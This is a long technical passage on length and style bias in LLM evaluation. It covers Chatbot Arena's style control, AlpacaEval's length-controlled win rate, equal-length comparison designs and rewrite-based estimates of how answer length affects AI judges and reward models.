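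Arena has also experimented with controls for emoji and tone, using an AI model to sort answers by tone into five categories from very negative to very positive. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask for insults with prompts such as "Roast me". A model that responds harshly to that request is following instructions, so a correction that treats the tone only as style would remove credit the model had earned.

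LMSYS called length a confounder but acknowledged that choosing confounders was partly a matter of interpretation. But in a comparison between models, length is a mediator, so the plain and corrected rankings measure different things. Arena now publishes both rankings for text, images, search and documents.

### The same method with other biases

Arena's *FAQ* gives style control as the reason for adding features to the Bradley–Terry model, so Arena was still using this regression to adjust for length in 2026. In May of that year, it added two more features. It had started turning 10% of its conversations with a single model into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Votes in these comparisons favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation.

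Position is a much easier case than length. If the site assigns sides at random, better content can't cause an answer to appear on the left, so no missing variable distorts the coefficient. Regression can then remove the effect of position without removing credit for anything else.

The second is more like length. LMArena found that Google's Gemini models did better in later rounds of a conversation when the previous answer also came from a Gemini model. Models may write better continuations of text from their own family. If so, correcting for this makes sense for comparing models on equal terms, but it hides a useful advantage from someone who plans to use one company's models throughout.

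### What agreement with voters proves

The main evidence that length control improved AlpacaEval is its agreement with Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between the two leaderboards rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Ignoring ties, the typical difference (root mean square) between a model's ranks on the two leaderboards fell from about 3.8 places to 2.2. The p-value for the improvement was 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the evidence for it is moderate.

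Dubois and colleagues compared their scores with Arena's ordinary votes, months before LMSYS introduced style control. Those votes may favor length too. LMSYS's coefficient of 0.249 is consistent with such a preference, but it could also arise because longer answers have better content. If voters like length for its own sake, a perfect correction would remove the effect of that preference from AlpacaEval, but the effect would still be present in the Arena ranking used to check the correction.

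The improvement therefore suggests that the AI judge rewarded length, or something that goes with it, more than voters did. Closer agreement is useful to a developer who wants to predict Arena's results cheaply, but it doesn't show that the correction removed the right amount of the judge's preference for length. If voters give length half as much weight as the judge does, removing only half of that preference could give the closest agreement.

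Agreement with Arena also depends on which models are compared. Many of the open models on AlpacaEval wrote long answers, and some of their developers may have trained them with that leaderboard in mind. Lowering those models' scores would improve agreement with Arena even if the correction treated the content of individual answers unfairly. A correlation between rankings can't reveal such errors, because it uses only one number per model.

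Agreement would be even weaker evidence for a judge trained to imitate the voters. In 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which replaces human votes on a new model with a reward model's predictions and then applies the usual ranking method. A reward model that learned the voters' preference for longer answers could predict the leaderboard very well, whether that preference was a mistake or a sensible choice of fuller answers.

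## What does a comparison of equal-length answers show?

A regression like AlpacaEval's calculates how a model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's. An evaluator can also collect verdicts on answers that are about equally long, which doesn't require a formula for the effect of length. Some evaluators keep only the pairs of answers that happen to match in length. Others tell both models how much to write, or replace the baseline's answer with one as long as the candidate's. These methods all control for length, but they measure different things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

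### Three designs

As before, Y(x, m) is the verdict for model x at length m. M(x) is the length of model x's answer when no length is imposed, with x = 1 for the candidate and x = 0 for the baseline. To keep the notation simple, we treat the verdict as a score that each answer gets separately.

| Design | What it estimates | Prompts it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep pairs that happen to match | E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))], given M(1) = M(0) | Only those with matching answers |
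| Give both models a budget of m words | E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)] | All |
| Match the baseline's answer to the candidate's length | E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1))] | All |

The first quantity is the total effect of choosing the candidate, restricted to prompts where the choice doesn't change the answer's length. *Bayesian Methods for Multiple Mediators* (2019), which analyzes emission controls at power plants, calls this a dissociative effect and stresses that it applies only to cases where the treatment leaves the mediator unchanged. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) adds that such effects provide no information about the indirect effect. An evaluator can find these prompts by sending every prompt to both models and comparing word counts. Exact matches are rare, so evaluators usually accept a small difference.

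The second quantity is a controlled direct effect, and the third is a natural direct effect that uses the candidate's answer lengths. In the earlier example of a company replacing its old model, the third quantity was 13 points. Pearl's version, which uses the old model's answer lengths, was 7 points.

Asking models to write to a set length requires an assumption that selecting pairs of equal-length answers does not. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, point out that the notation for an outcome at a set mediator value assumes that only the value matters, not how it came about. The assumption fails if a 300-word answer written to order gets a different verdict from the one that the model's answer would have got had it come out at 300 words anyway. Evaluators who only want to know which model does better under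 a 300-word limit don't need the assumption, because the limit is then part of the task.

### Content per word

Suppose a baseline makes 3 useful points in 300 words, model A makes 6 in 600 words, and model B makes 3 in 600 words. The judge counts only useful points, so A's usual answers beat the baseline's and B's tie with them.

An evaluator now limits every answer to 300 words, and each model shortens its answers in proportion. A makes 3 points and ties with the baseline, although its usual answers contain twice as much content. B makes 1.5 points on average and loses, although its usual answers contain as much content as the baseline's. The test measures content per word instead of how much content a reader usually gets.

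The result also depends on what a model leaves out when it shortens an answer, or adds when it lengthens one:

| Comparison | A's points against the baseline's | B's points against the baseline's |
|---|---|---|
| Usual answers | 6 to 3, A wins | 3 to 3, a tie |
| All at 300 words, shortened in proportion | 3 to 3, a tie | 1.5 to 3, B loses |
| All at 300 words, with padding cut first | 3 to 3, a tie | 3 to 3, a tie |
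| Baseline lengthened to 600 words with new points at the same rate | 6 to 6, a tie | 3 to 6, B loses |
| Baseline lengthened to 600 words with padding | 6 to 3, A wins | 3 to 3, a tie |

Whether B loses or ties at 300 words depends on how well it can separate padding from useful content. If the evaluator lengthens the baseline's answers instead, A's result depends on whether the baseline can add useful content. Both outcomes depend on how the models respond to instructions, which an evaluator cannot infer from their usual answers.

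Content per word is a sensible measure for an app with room for only a few lines, or for readers in a hurry. Someone who wants a full account of a subject would do better with A than with the baseline, and the 300-word comparison can't show this.

### When lengths match by chance

Keeping only the matching pairs avoids telling models what to write, but these pairs may be unusual. Suppose each useful point takes 100 words. The baseline always makes 3 points and adds 100 words of padding, for 400 words in total. The candidate makes 3, 4 or 5 points and adds 0, 100 or 200 words of padding, and all nine combinations are equally common.

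Only two of the nine are 400 words long: one makes 3 points with 100 words of padding, and the other makes 4 points with none. Overall, the candidate's padding is unrelated to how many points it makes. In the matching pairs, however, an answer with more points must have less padding to stay at 400 words. Length is a collider because content and padding both affect it (content → length ← padding), so selecting on length makes them negatively related.

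The matching pairs also misrepresent the candidate. It averages 4 points and 100 words of padding overall, but 3.5 points and 50 words of padding in the matching pairs. An evaluator who looked only at those pairs would see half its true lead in content and half its average padding.

The prompts behind equal-length pairs can also differ from those in the full set. In *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chacón Sartori and García (2026) compared methods for choosing the passages a model reads before it answers a research question. The same model wrote all the answers, with a cap of 300 tokens. On 200 questions about computer science, answers based on their own method won 57.4% of decided comparisons against a simpler method. The rate was 50.0% among pairs whose lengths were within 200 characters, and 44.8% among pairs within 50 characters. Chacón Sartori and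 García note that most answers in this last group were too short to differ in structure. Such pairs provide little evidence about questions that need a longer answer.

On 200 questions about materials science, the win rate fell only from 58.9% to 56.1% when the two answers were within 200 characters of each other in length, and to 54.8% when they were within 50. The difference between the two fields may be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the 50.0% figure runs from 39.8% to 60.4%. Chacón Sartori and García treat the difference as a pattern for others to follow up.

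Even a real fall to 50% would not show that the judge had rewarded length for its own sake. Both methods supplied about 2,000 tokens of passages, and the cap on answers was the same. Chacón Sartori and García therefore attribute systematic differences in answer length to what the chosen passages gave the model to work with. If better passages give it more to say, the graph contains

passages → content → length

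and matching on length discards many of the pairs in which the better passages helped.

Selecting on length can also unintentionally change other features. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) found this in *JudgeSense*, a benchmark for testing AI judges. They started from pairs of answers with human votes. Annotators had preferred the longer answer in about 70% of usable comparisons, so a judge could have done well by always picking it. To prevent this, the researchers kept equal numbers of pairs in which the longer answer had won and lost, discarding only pairs in which it had won.

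In an early version, Bellibatlu and colleagues chose which pairs to discard by the margin of the human vote. Annotators were then unanimous on 16% of the pairs in one group and 54% in the other, so a judge that was good at judging close pairs would have looked biased about length. They fixed this by giving both groups the same mix of vote counts. The final set has 130 pairs, with 49 unanimous pairs in each half. The same fix would be much harder for content, because someone would first have to measure it.

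### When few lengths match

Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, trained six language models further on medical material. AI judges then compared each trained model with its original version on 516 hypothetical patient cases written by clinicians. All six trained models tended to write more than the originals, four of them more than twice as much. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on the cases where the longer answer had at most 25% more words than the shorter one. With Gemma-4-31B as the judge, and ties counting as half a win, the results were:

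| Trained model | Median length relative to the original | Win rate, all 516 cases | Win rate, similar lengths | Cases with similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 1.20 | 89.1% | 85.8% | 88 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.27 | 73.1% | 69.8% | 217 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 2.37 | 59.0% | 45.5% | 44 |
| Apertus-8B | 2.44 | 75.3% | 59.5% | 42 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 2.55 | 82.3% | 74.0% | 50 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 3.93 | 50.5% | 58.3% | 6 |

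The check has the most data for the two models whose answer lengths changed least, where it was least necessary. Only 6 to 50 cases remained for each of the other four, and Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues say the check has little power for them. On EuroLLM-9B's six remaining cases, its win rate rose by 8 points according to Gemma-4-31B but fell by 17 points according to a second judge, Qwen3.8-27B. Apertus-8B is the only model whose 95% interval for answers of similar length (46.4% to 73.8%) excludes its win rate on all cases.

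Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues conclude that the wins of Apertus-8B, OLMo-2-32B and EuroLLM-22B partly reflect length. They found that the judge preferred these three models more strongly when their answers were longer relative to the originals' (correlations of 0.14 to 0.16). The conclusion is reasonable if "reflect length" includes whatever the extra words contained. On HealthBench, a separate test in which an AI grader checks answers against physician-written criteria, Apertus-8B and OLMo-2-32B each gained at least 18 points for completeness, apparently because their longer answers covered more of what the physicians had asked for. Some of the advantage that disappears at similar lengths may therefore have been deserved.

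The same check is much more informative for the trained Gemma-3-27B against MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google. Their answers were of similar length in 233 cases. The trained model won 56.9% of these and 58.8% of all cases, so differences in length explain little of its lead with this judge. With Qwen3.8-27B as the judge, it won 52.8% of all cases and 48.1% of those with answers of similar length, so the choice of judge mattered more than controlling for length.

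### Writing to a word budget

A length budget produces equal-length answers to every prompt, so it leaves enough cases to compare. But it can change what a model gets right as well as how much it writes.

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) selected 115 benchmark problems on which small models had done better than large ones. In a follow-up experiment, the small models led by 44.2 percentage points on these problems when given ordinary instructions. Hakim then told the models to be brief, for example by solving mathematics problems in under 50 words. The large models' accuracy rose by 26.3 points and the small models' fell by 3.1. On the mathematical word problems, the small models' 13.1-point lead became a 7.7-point lead for the large models. On science questions, the small models' 27.3-point lead became a 15.9-point lead for the large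 models.

These problems have known answers, so a judge who likes or dislikes long answers can't have caused the reversals. The effect is probably much smaller on ordinary problems, though. Hakim selected only 13 of the mathematics problems and 11 of the science questions, and chose them because large models did badly on them with ordinary instructions. That left room for almost any change of instruction to help. The brevity limit also didn't help on reading comprehension, where the small models' lead grew from 23.5 points to 24.3.

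The experiment still shows that a model given a length budget does more than cut words from its usual answer. The assumption that Imai and colleagues describe is therefore doubtful here if we want to know how the usual answers would do without their extra length.

### Does content explain the remaining preference?

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarize 200 science articles from the Guardian and four AI judges compare the summaries in pairs. Among the first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs. The researchers then required each summary to be within 10% of a target of one-tenth the article's length. A program counted the words and sent each draft back for revision until it complied. After these revisions, the longer summary won about 57% of decided pairs,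 ranging from 54.7% to 59.1% across the four judges.

The average difference in length between winning and losing summaries fell from 13 or 14 words to about one. Zarei and colleagues conclude that they can attribute the remaining preference to content more confidently than to verbosity. The smaller difference makes word count a less likely explanation, but it is weaker evidence that content explains the preference, because equally long summaries can also differ in tone, sentence structure and the order in which the judge sees them.

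It's also unclear how much of the fall from 74% to 57% came from removing an effect of length itself. Most first drafts were too short. The median draft from GLM-4.5-Air had only 23% of the target number of words, so it had to become more than four times as long. The message returned with a short draft suggested adding words to include more important details. A model that followed this advice improved its summary's content along with its length. Judges may have preferred the longer drafts because they were more informative, in which case the budget narrowed a real difference in quality.

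Zarei and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure guarantees a summary's length but not its meaning. They found almost no correlation (0.03 on average) between the number of revisions and the judges' preferences. This makes it less likely that repeated revision damaged the summaries, but it doesn't show that their content stayed the same.

The order of presentation is a bigger problem for the claim about content. The judges saw every pair of length-controlled summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. They picked the same position both times, and therefore different summaries, in 24% to 53% of pairs. The rate depended on the judge and on whether the article came before or after the summaries. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article.

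Because every pair appeared in both orders, this habit can't give one summarizer an overall advantage. But it does mean many individual verdicts weren't stable preferences for the content of either summary. In a further test, the judges first wrote an analysis of each summary, then compared the two on four criteria and could call them equal. They chose the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and called the summaries equal both times in 51% to 67%. In many of the earlier forced choices, the judges probably couldn't reliably tell the summaries apart.

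The judges were least consistent on informativeness. Even with the analysis and the option of a tie, swapping the order of the summaries changed the verdict on this criterion in 43% of comparisons (the median across judges and layouts), against 4% for fluency. Summaries of equal length can include different facts, and the judges often couldn't choose consistently between them. Content probably explains part of the remaining preference, especially where a judge picked the same summary in both orders. Measuring that part would require human ratings of the summaries, which Zarei and colleagues didn't collect, or edits that change one feature at a time.

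### Matching the baseline to the candidate

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, left the candidate's answers alone and changed the baseline's. They start from the assumption that an answer's quality is the sum of two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that a judge will accept the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, and by definition not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. It is estimated with a statistical measure called conditional entropy.

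Some of their experiments fit this split. When they pasted the same answer three times, the information stayed the same but the win rate against the original fell below 50%, which they attribute to lower consistency. Asking GPT-4 for more detail raised its win rate against its own usual answers from 50% to 65.8%, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 16.0%. These results show that both kinds of change affect verdicts, but not that the two parts simply add up or that length has no effect on desirability.

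Hu and colleagues built their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, by having GPT-4 answer each AlpacaEval prompt five times, with a different length range each time. GPT-4 also judged these answers against its usual ones, which averaged 364 words.

| Requested length | Average length | Win rate against the usual answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–200 words | 146 words | 20.7% |
| 200–400 words | 355 words | 47.3% |
| 400–600 words | 541 words | 62.6% |
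| 600–800 words | 708 words | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 words | 913 words | 67.0% |

The second row helps check the assumption that it doesn't matter why an answer is a given length. The answers written under a length instruction were about as long as the usual ones and did almost as well, so the instruction itself seems to have done little harm. But this tests the assumption only near GPT-4's usual length, and stretching an answer to 900 words is a much bigger change.

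In the last row, the win rate falls even though the measured information keeps rising. Hu and colleagues explain that very long answers can lose desirability, for example by becoming less consistent. This is plausible, but it means desirability depends on length after all.

AdapAlpaca compares each candidate answer with the baseline answer in the same length range. The ranges are wide, so a 60-word answer can still be compared with one of 190 words. Hu and colleagues tested the benchmark on GPT-4 with three sets of instructions. In the third, which they call "Quality Enhancement", they asked for an answer that is detailed, relevant and logical. They also had 25 people who work with language models judge the same comparisons.

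| Instruction | People, usual baseline | AI judge, usual baseline | Length-controlled win rate | People, matched baseline | AI judge, matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

The AI judge's win rates were within about one point of people's when the answers were the same length, and three to five points away otherwise. This is good evidence that the judge is a better substitute for people when lengths match, at least for this model.

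Hu and colleagues also criticize the length-controlled win rate of Dubois and colleagues because it differs from people's verdicts by as much as 24 points. But those verdicts were on answers of unequal length, while the score predicts verdicts on answers of equal length. The score differs from people's verdicts on length-matched answers by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. The regression used to calculate it still does worse than the direct comparison, but by much less than Hu and colleagues suggest.

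People's own verdicts changed a lot when the lengths matched. Concise answers won 10.8% of the time against the usual baseline and 29.6% against the matched one. Matching therefore removes something that people respond to as well as something that AI judges respond to. On Hu and colleagues' own account, length affects verdicts mainly through information:

length → information → verdict

If a model's answers are longer because they contain more information, length is a mediator, and the information is often what the reader wanted. Comparing answers of equal length stops a model from gaining by lengthening its answers, as intended, but it also removes the credit for telling the reader more.

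Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. In a study of DPO that used AdapAlpaca, the method made the answers of three Tülu 2 models between 39% and 45% longer.

| Model size | Gain in win rate from DPO, usual baseline | Gain in win rate from DPO, matched baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4.73 points | 3.20 points |
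| 13 billion parameters | 6.47 points | 5.10 points |
| 70 billion parameters | 8.33 points | 6.96 points |

Between 68% and 84% of the gain therefore remains against the matched baseline. These shares are somewhat too high, because the win rates against that baseline started closer to 50%. In log-odds, 53% to 67% of the gain remains. By either measure, DPO seems to have improved the answers at a given length too.

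However, the remaining gain is not quite the effect of DPO with length held fixed, because the model trained with DPO wrote longer answers and so was compared with longer baseline answers than the original model was. If GPT-4 writes better answers at 300 words than at 150, the trained model was compared with better answers, and the matched gain understates its improvement.

### What equal length leaves open

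Two 300-word answers can still differ in tone and layout. One may be a cheerful list with bold headings and the other a plain paragraph. Votes on Chatbot Arena suggest that such differences can matter, and Hu and colleagues list style and formatting among the biases they didn't examine. An evaluator could keep only pairs that also match in tone and layout, but matching on length alone left one of the medical models with six cases. Editing a finished answer can keep its tone and layout fixed, provided the edit doesn't also change the content.

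Presentation order is easier to deal with. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders and count the result as a tie if the verdict changes. This prevents position from deciding a comparison, although it can't be used to tell which answer was better.

None of the designs gives a model full credit for choosing a suitable length. A good assistant answers a simple question in a line and a difficult one in two pages. A fixed budget prevents this, and selecting matching pairs leaves out the prompts where the model's answer differed in length from the baseline's. Matching the baseline to the candidate can hide a bad choice, because a candidate answer that is far too long is then compared with one that is also far too long.

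Hu and colleagues present one example as a success for AdapAlpaca. The prompt asks whether a particular tweet is offensive, and the candidate's answer runs to more than 500 words. When the baseline answer was much shorter, GPT-4 preferred the candidate's answer and people preferred the baseline. When the baseline answer was also more than 500 words, GPT-4 and people agreed. But people had preferred the short answer, which was not an option in the matched comparison.

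## What happens when an answer is rewritten to change only its length?

Comparing answers of equal length leaves their content free to differ. An evaluator can instead rewrite one answer to change its length but not its content, and see whether the verdict changes. If an editor could change only the length, content could not confound the comparison, and any change in the verdict would be an effect of length.

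Evaluators who need thousands of rewrites usually use a language model to change the length of each answer. The model may also fix typos, change the tone or drop a fact, so the main difficulty is separating the effect of length from the effects of these other changes.

### Rewriting once

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of estimating how much a feature such as length affects a reward model's scores. All three start with answers already sorted into long and short.

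The naive estimate is the average score of the long answers minus the average score of the short ones. It includes the effects of everything else that differs between the two groups, such as how much information the answers contain and how carefully their authors wrote them.

For the single-rewrite estimate, a language model shortens every long answer and lengthens every short one, and the researcher compares each answer with its rewrite. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o and told it to change only the length. Because the two versions share a prompt, a topic and most of their content, other differences between the original long and short answers affect the estimate much less.

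GPT-4o corrects typos even when nobody asks it to. Suppose that extra length raises a score by w and tidier writing raises it by t. Lengthening a sloppy short answer then raises its score by w + t, so the estimate of w is too high. Shortening a sloppy long answer lowers its score by only w − t, so the estimate is too low. The two errors cancel only if tidying helps long and short answers equally and the dataset has equal numbers of each.

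### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues' solution is to rewrite each rewrite back to the original length, and then leave the original out of the comparison:

- for a long answer, score(shortened, then lengthened) − score(shortened)
- for a short answer, score(lengthened) − score(lengthened, then shortened)

Both texts in each comparison have now been through GPT-4o, so neither has typos. The paper shows the difference this makes with an example in which the feature is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. The researchers had added typos to the reviews that start with a vowel.

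| Version of the review | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites suggests that it does not lower it.

Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. The first is that side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it shortens an answer as when it lengthens one. The second is that the score is a sum of two parts:

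score = f(length, features that rewriting leaves alone) + g(side effects)

The average difference between the two rewrites is then

f(long) + E[g] − f(short) − E[g] = f(long) − f(short)

The first assumption makes E[g], the average contribution of the side effects, the same for both rewrites. The second lets us subtract it without affecting the rest. Reber and colleagues say the method works when both assumptions hold, but don't claim that they always do.

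### Scores with a ceiling

The second assumption fails when a judge's scale has a maximum. Suppose a judge gives scores out of 10, an untidy short answer scores 8, and length and tidiness would each add 2 points on their own. Lengthening the untidy answer raises its score to 10, so length has an effect of 2 points. But the tidy short version also scores 10, and the tidy long version can't score more, so the double-rewrite estimate is 0.

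A ceiling on scores can also make an unbiased judge look biased. Suppose the maximum score is 5 and every rewrite is equally likely to make an answer one point better or one point worse, whatever its length. Answers that scored 3 still average 3, but those that scored 5 can only stay at 5 or fall to 4, so they average 4.5. If the long answers in a dataset score 5 and the short ones score 3, shortening seems to lower scores by half a point, while lengthening seems to have no effect. A study that rewrites each answer only once would then find a preference for length that the judge doesn't have.

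Evaluators can check for a ceiling effect by looking separately at answers that scored well below the maximum. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) does this for a different bias, the effect of prior scores on a judge's ratings. Ratings fell more near the top of the five-point scale, as expected with a ceiling. But ratings further from the top also fell, by an average of 0.23 points, so the ceiling could not explain the whole drop.

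Judges' scores may also be unevenly spaced, so that the step from 2 to 3 represents a bigger improvement than the step from 3 to 4. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that treating them as evenly spaced distorts estimates of effects, and that more data does not fix the problem.

### Testing the double rewrite

Reber and colleagues tested the three estimates in cases where they knew roughly the right answer. In the film-review test, they took reviews that start with a vowel and put typos into a growing share of the words. The naive and single-rewrite estimates became more and more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

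In a second test, the researchers replaced the reward model with a classifier that rates how positive a film review is. Length should hardly affect its output. They chose the reviews so that length and sentiment became steadily more correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate changed a lot as the correlation increased. Both rewriting estimates stayed near zero, although the single-rewrite one drifted downward, so a single rewrite removed most of the error. The second rewrite mattered more in the typo test, which the researchers designed to give rewriting a large side effect.

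They then applied the method to several top reward models. The naive estimates of the effect of length were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates, and Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly a product of naive evaluation. One of the models came from NCSOFT, whose researchers had tried to correct length bias and other faults in an earlier model. Judging by the double-rewrite estimates, they had reduced length bias by less than it first appeared.

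Longer answers do get higher scores from these models, so the naive estimates are still accurate as descriptions. But the rewrites suggest that most of the score difference comes from something other than the words GPT-4o adds when asked for a longer version.

### Facts that do not come back

The paper prints eight randomly chosen sets of length rewrites from a question-answering dataset, with their scores. The longer of the original and the first rewrite scores higher in all eight sets, by 0.019 on average. The longer of the two rewrites scores higher in only five, and its average lead is 0.002. Eight cases are too few for an estimate, but they suggest that most of the longer version's lead disappears when both versions are rewrites.

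Part of the change in score comes from tidying. GPT-4o turned one original answer, a hasty list of the "pros for ssd's", into clean, punctuated entries. The answer scored 0.134 at first, 0.174 after GPT-4o lengthened it and 0.163 after GPT-4o shortened it again, so it kept most of its gain when it lost the extra words.

Loss of content could also explain part of the difference between the single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates. Suppose a long answer contains six facts and its shortened version keeps four. A language model that sees only the shortened version can't reliably restore the other two, so it lengthens the answer by elaborating on the four that remain. The single-rewrite estimate compares six facts with four, while both answers in the double-rewrite estimate contain four, so the double-rewrite estimate is closer to the effect of words alone. A developer who wants to know what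 users would lose from shorter answers needs the single-rewrite estimate, because it includes the effect of the missing facts.

GPT-4o may also add information whenever it lengthens an answer and remove it whenever it shortens one. This side effect depends on the direction of the rewrite, so the second rewrite doesn't cancel it, and the estimated effect of length includes it. That would usually make the estimate too high, so it can't easily explain why the estimates for top reward models were so small.

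### Verdicts that flip

Kim and colleagues used rewrites to look for individual verdicts that depend on length. They started with 699,000 labeled pairs of answers and divided answers into five classes by length. They kept the 225,358 pairs in which the preferred answer was in a longer class than the other, apart from the most extreme differences, and drew 50,000 of them at random. GPT-4o-mini then wrote two kinds of variant:

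- Variants with the same content but a different length. It added or removed filler, redundant phrases and repeated sentences, or it paraphrased the answer or changed its format.
- Variants with the same length but different content. It removed details or replaced facts, for example by changing a singer's "fourth studio album" to his fifth.

Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. Kim and colleagues replaced A with variants about as short as B, and B with variants about as long as A. They counted a flip each time the preference reversed, and called a pair length-biased if more than half of its comparisons flipped. By this rule, 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.43%) were length-biased. In most pairs, either nearly all the comparisons flipped or hardly any did.

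The rule gives some protection against side effects. If the reward model just scored GPT-4o-mini's wording higher, the variants of B would beat A, but the variants of A would still beat B. With equal numbers of each, half the comparisons would flip, which is not enough for the pair to count as biased. A pair counts as biased only if A sometimes loses after GPT-4o-mini shortens it and B sometimes wins after GPT-4o-mini lengthens it.

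Kim and colleagues deliberately chose pairs in which the longer answer had won, about a third of the collection, so the 47.43% is not the share of all preferences that depend on length. The verdicts they tested came from one small model, OpenLLaMA-3B, which they used to rescore every pair, rather than from the original labelers.

Some verdicts on nearly equal answers would flip after almost any edit. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), a study of AI judges, therefore reports only the changes in verdict beyond those expected by chance. Kim and colleagues' figure also includes the changes expected by chance.

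The most serious doubt is whether the rewrites preserved the content. To check this, Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on about 945,000 of the rewritten pairs. But they labeled each pair by the instruction that produced it, so a rewrite meant to preserve content was labeled as preserving it even if it lost a fact. The classifier could learn to recognize typical results of each instruction without learning to notice missing facts. It accepted more than 99% of the rewrites that were meant to keep their content. If shortening A removed something useful, B may have deserved to win afterwards.

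### Does a preference at equal length reflect content?

Kim and colleagues used the flips to retrain reward models. Where a shortened version of A lost to B, they added the pair to the training data with B labeled as the better answer. This label relies on their assumption that any preference between answers of about the same length reflects content quality.

Of two answers classed as "about the same length", one can be twice as long as the other. The middle class runs from 98 to 204 tokens, the next from 204 to 377, and the last from 377 to 5,220. The last class varies less than its range suggests, because only about 5.6% of answers are longer than 512 tokens.

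In a more direct test, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) had five AI judges compare 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and the other in plain prose. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Content can't explain these preferences, and length is unlikely to explain Claude's, because Claude didn't favor longer answers in a separate test.

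Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for every judge except GPT-4o. The human figure is rough, because one of the two was Soumik and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Most of these judges still seem to be more influenced by formatting than people are, so the assumption is false for at least some judges. This also matters for the flips, because some of Kim and colleagues' same-content rewrites turned prose into bullet points.

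Kim and colleagues' training data rely on a second doubtful judgment, that an answer's same-length variants are worse than the original. One of their methods for writing the variants is to elaborate on the original, and many readers would prefer their own example of this, which adds the titles of two of a singer's hits.

### A coin flip on short winners

Kim and colleagues tested the retrained models on pairs from Chatbot Arena in which the winning answer was at least two length classes shorter than the losing one. They call a reward model's accuracy on these pairs its length-controlled accuracy. This is different from AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which uses all the prompts.

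| Reward model | Accuracy when the much shorter answer won | Average accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, the baseline | 24.9% | 48.6% |
| ODIN, an earlier correction for length | 46.3% | 49.6% |
| The baseline, retrained on the rewrites | 49.3% | 50.6% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B, trained on the rewrites | 50.8% | 48.6% |

People preferred the shorter answer in every pair in this test, so a program that always picked the shorter answer would score 100%, and random guessing would score about 50%. The baseline scored 24.9%, which shows a strong tendency to pick the longer answer. The new model scored 50.8%, which shows that this tendency is gone, but not that the model can tell when a short answer is better. Testing the same models on pairs in which people preferred a much longer answer would help show whether they can.

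RewardBench, a general test for reward models, also asks for a choice between two answers, and every model in the table performs close to chance on it. Retraining the baseline raised its accuracy on safety questions from 33.4% to 52.9% but lowered it on ordinary chat from 71.8% to 49.1%. Kim and colleagues describe the new scores as more balanced across categories, but we would also expect scores near 50% in every category from a model that had stopped using length and learned little to replace it.

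Other results are more encouraging. On the factual questions in a newer version of RewardBench, which offers four answers per question, retraining raised the baseline's accuracy from 36.4% to 46.1%. Kim and colleagues also used the reward models to train language models. Those trained with the two new reward models won 31% to 33% of comparisons with Llama 2 7B Chat, against 28% for the one trained with the baseline, and their answers were about half as long. The higher plain win rate is good evidence that the new reward models learned more than a preference for short answers. But when the researchers repeated the evaluation with two newer Llama models, the lead was only about one percentage point.

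### Filler and completeness

A judge's preference for long answers may come from their length or their completeness. Soumik tried to separate the two with two kinds of edit. In 50 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded a short answer from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts. In another 25 pairs, a program cut a thorough answer of about 485 words to around 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete.

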